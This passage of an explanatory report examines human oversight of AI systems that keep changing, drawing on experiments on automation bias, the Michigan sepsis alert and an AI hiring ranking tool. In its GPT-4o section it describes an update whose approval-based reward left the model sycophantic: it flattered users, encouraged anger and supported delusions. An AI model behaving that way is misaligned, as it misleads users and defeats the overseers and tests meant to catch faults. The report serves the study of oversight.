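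The compatibility measure would take little extra work to use, because the provider already has 2,000 test applications that a panel has judged. If the January model agrees with the panel on 1,800 of them and the June model agrees on 1,720 of those, compatibility is 95.6%. The provider should make this comparison with the version that the overseer last studied, because small incompatibilities from month to month can add up. But a high score does not rule out faults that the old model already had, such as January's 5-point deduction for career breaks.

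Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system has started making different mistakes. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 maths tasks correctly both before a model update and after it, seven weeks later, but not the same seven. With so few tasks, some of the difference could be chance. An overseer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen 58% both times.

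Hatherley warns of risks to health and safety in the period just after an update, when people still act on their old mental model. Participants in the assembly-line experiment had 75 rounds, with immediate feedback, to adjust to one update. The ranking tool's overseer gets a new model every month and seldom learns whether a ranking was right, so they may never fully adjust. Ferrario and Hatherley add that a user's understanding can go out of date when the provider redesigns the interface or changes the oversight procedure.

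### Experiments on declining reliability

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether physicians would notice a diagnostic AI system becoming less reliable, which is almost exactly what Article 14(4) assumes overseers can do. The system advised 48 participants, and its reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Half saw the advice first, and the other half made their own assessment before seeing it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported noticing the decline without a prompt. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

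Participants' average trust in the system did fall, however, from 3.40 to 3.03, and their confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who made their own assessment first also became less confident in it, although their assessments were no worse. Participants seem to have sensed that something was wrong and partly blamed themselves. Such self-doubt is a problem because overriding the system requires a person to trust their own judgement over the system's.

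A sudden collapse in the quality of AI advice is easier to notice, but people still adjust slowly. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier studies, including one in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the share of correct advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. Good moves made up 69.6% of the group's final choices in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8% in the first five after it, and 32.8% in the last five. Only four of the 48 people whose results Liu could compare individually got back to 90% of their earlier level. The moves they chose before seeing advice showed no similar decline, so the bad advice caused the fall in their results.

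Liu's other data show how experience changes automation bias. In a study of art judgements and another of skin conditions, the AI system gave wrong advice on five of 24 cases. The share of correct answers on those five cases fell after people saw the advice:

| Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after wrong advice | Own mistakes corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts judging art | 51% | 34% | 31% |
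| People with 15.5 years' average experience in dermatology | 51% | 44% | 10% |

The experienced group was better at resisting bad advice but made much less use of good advice. Among the art participants, those who did best when the system was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A deployer therefore cannot treat frequent overrides as proof of good oversight, because an overseer who rejects everything will also reject the system's correct answers. The tasks and participants differed between the two studies, so experience may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

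Feedback helps people judge how far to rely on a system. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the adviser's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper acknowledges that feedback this prompt and clear may be rare in practice, and a second experiment removed it to test its role. But feedback did not have the same effect in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, where people received it immediately while the reliability of an automated aid changed. Their results rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust did not.

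Nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done, so the ranking tool's overseer is more like the physicians who missed the decline than like people who see the right answer after every question.

### Explanations, training and update notices

Several aids improve what people know or feel about an AI system but not their decisions when it fails. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial taught people to judge their own performance at logic problems more accurately. Among those who had judged it badly, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but they did no better than before on problems where the AI system's advice was wrong.

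The evidence on explanations and transparency is mixed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and one in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. Liu cites a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, while feedback meant to calibrate their trust added little. Another 2025 study, by Nair and colleagues, found that misleading advice influenced people less when they had asked for advice than when they had not. The ranking tool could apply this finding by showing recruiters a score only after they have read an application, but that would defeat its purpose of deciding what they read first.

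A system can also signal uncertainty by declining to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received advice every time gradually accepted less of it. When the system sometimes abstained, experts' acceptance did not decline, but non-experts accepted less. The advice was always appropriate, so the experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people reject bad advice.

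*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which merely announcing an update helped restore trust after failures. An update notice that restores trust without evidence that the system has improved could make oversight worse.

Their own experiment tested what a notice should contain. The 280 participants corrected the moves of a software agent that had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed an updated agent. The researchers warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. One group got only a text notice, and the new agent replaced the old one automatically. The others watched both agents side by side and chose between them. They saw the agents on the board where they had just corrected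 the old agent's moves, on a random board, or on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse across all boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They could see that the agent had learned their corrections and apparently took this as proof that it had improved overall. They also rated their demonstration higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A provider that chose its update notices by user satisfaction could therefore easily choose the kind that makes users less likely to notice a decline.

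The participants were not professionals, and a game has a known score. Even so, the result suggests that when the ranking tool's provider chooses the ten sample vacancies to show the overseer before each release, it should pick those on which the two models disagree most and avoid relying on cases the overseer has previously corrected. Since nobody knows the true score of a ranking, the provider would have to use the panel's judgements to decide which model is better.

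### The sepsis alert in Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a locked model, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its coefficients as static. The model therefore stayed the same in spring 2020, when COVID-19 changed the hospital's patient population.

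Nurses at one hospital noticed a problem with its sepsis model because they were getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The committee's chair co-wrote a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), which attributes the false alerts to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

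Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Calendar week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

In the first week, the share of patients with an alert was already rising, but the total number of alerts barely changed because the hospitals had fewer patients. If the committee had checked that share weekly, it might have noticed the change a week or two before it acted. The total would have looked normal for longer.

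Neither count shows that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. They add that even correct alerts can disrupt the work of overstretched staff. The committee stopped the system on evidence that it had become a burden, without waiting for the months of outcome data that a proper test of accuracy can require. This was a reasonable decision for a safety measure that staff could manage without.

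Nurses could not see which sepsis patients the model had missed. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The model had this serious weakness before the pandemic, but the hospital switched the alerts off because there were too many of them. Similarly, an overseer of the ranking tool will easily notice an unqualified applicant at the top of the list but is likely to miss a good one in 150th place.

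The hospital stopped the alerts and did not return to an earlier model, which would have been no better adapted to COVID-19. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested that version on 227,091 hospital stays. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, but its performance varied considerably between institutions, and most would still have to manage many false alerts. Local training also creates a new difficulty for overseers. Hatherley notes that separately trained copies of a system can give different answers for identical patients, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may need a separate mental model of each copy.

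### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they appear to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

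Expert testers at OpenAI were the first to notice. Before the release, some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

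The rest happened within a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, which it completed the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm.
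- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

By then, users had widely reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting only a few days could still affect many of them.

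The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the new model, which had learned partly from what users liked. This problem matters for any system that learns from approval. For the same reason, recruiters' agreement with the ranking tool is weak evidence.

OpenAI could restore the old version because it had kept it, but this also removed the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data. Afterwards it decided to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

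In both cases the change was abrupt, and many people experienced it at once and could complain. The ranking tool's deduction for career breaks grows by at most 2 points a month, and applicants never see their scores. Its overseer is therefore unlikely to receive many complaints at once, as the Michigan committee and OpenAI did.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and argues that one of their two flaws is assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most research suggests they cannot. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrode the scores of risk assessment tools, but often to detain people whom the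 tools recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. It is also somewhat contradictory to adopt a system because it predicts better than people and then ask those people to check its predictions.

The second flaw is that requiring oversight that does not work gives a false sense of security and makes a faulty system look acceptable. It also shifts blame to the people who operate the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the leaders who chose to use the system were more responsible than the officers who operated it.

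The critique applies only partly to the AI Act as adopted. Oversight is only one of the Act's requirements, and a provider cannot use it to excuse an inaccurate system. But the Act does not expressly require the provider to show in an experiment that real overseers can catch the system's errors. The ranking tool's provider could point to its override controls and its half-page notes without ever finding out whether anyone can use them.

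Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. If the system keeps learning, the experimental evidence goes out of date as the model changes. On Green's reasoning, the provider would have to repeat the experiment after significant changes, and stop retraining or withdraw the tool if people could no longer oversee it. The ranking tool's plan comes close to this, because it slows retraining to once a quarter after poor results in the twice-yearly test with deliberate errors.

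### What institutions can do that one overseer cannot

Green's criticism concerns people who judge an algorithm's individual outputs. Green recommends oversight by organisations, including continued monitoring of how staff respond to the algorithm. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a hospital could divide the work of oversight. Doctors and nurses would report when the system's predictions conflict with their own judgement or when they start seeing different kinds of patients. A committee would monitor the statistics, keep track of new equipment and software, and decide whether to retrain or switch off a model. Staff will stop reporting unless it is easy and they hear what became of their reports.

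Michigan's experience supports this arrangement. A single nurse could not have known whether the extra alerts came from the model or from an unusual shift, but the committee could combine reports from many nurses and had the power to act on them. For a system that keeps learning, the committee would also need to know which version was in use when each report came in. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model in a new clinical setting, without showing staff its output, before relying on it. A provider could do the same with every retrained version.

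The GPT-4o case is a reason not to expect too much from institutions. OpenAI had expert testers, usage data, full access to the model and the authority to withhold it, but still released the update. The testers' doubts had no formal weight against good test results. A company also has reasons to favour a release that its customers seem to like. Institutions therefore need to set rules in advance for whose objection can delay an update and what evidence can overcome it.

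The retail chain could set up a small version of the Michigan committee. Recruiters in each region would report rankings that surprised them, and the overseer would compare these reports with the monthly figures and the provider's notes. If three recruiters had independently reported good older applicants near the bottom of their lists in April, the chain would have had a reason to count ages two months earlier than it did. A shop with twelve employees and two vacancies a year cannot do this because it will never see enough rankings to recognise a pattern. It depends on the provider to collect reports from all its customers and to have somebody with the power to hold back the next model.
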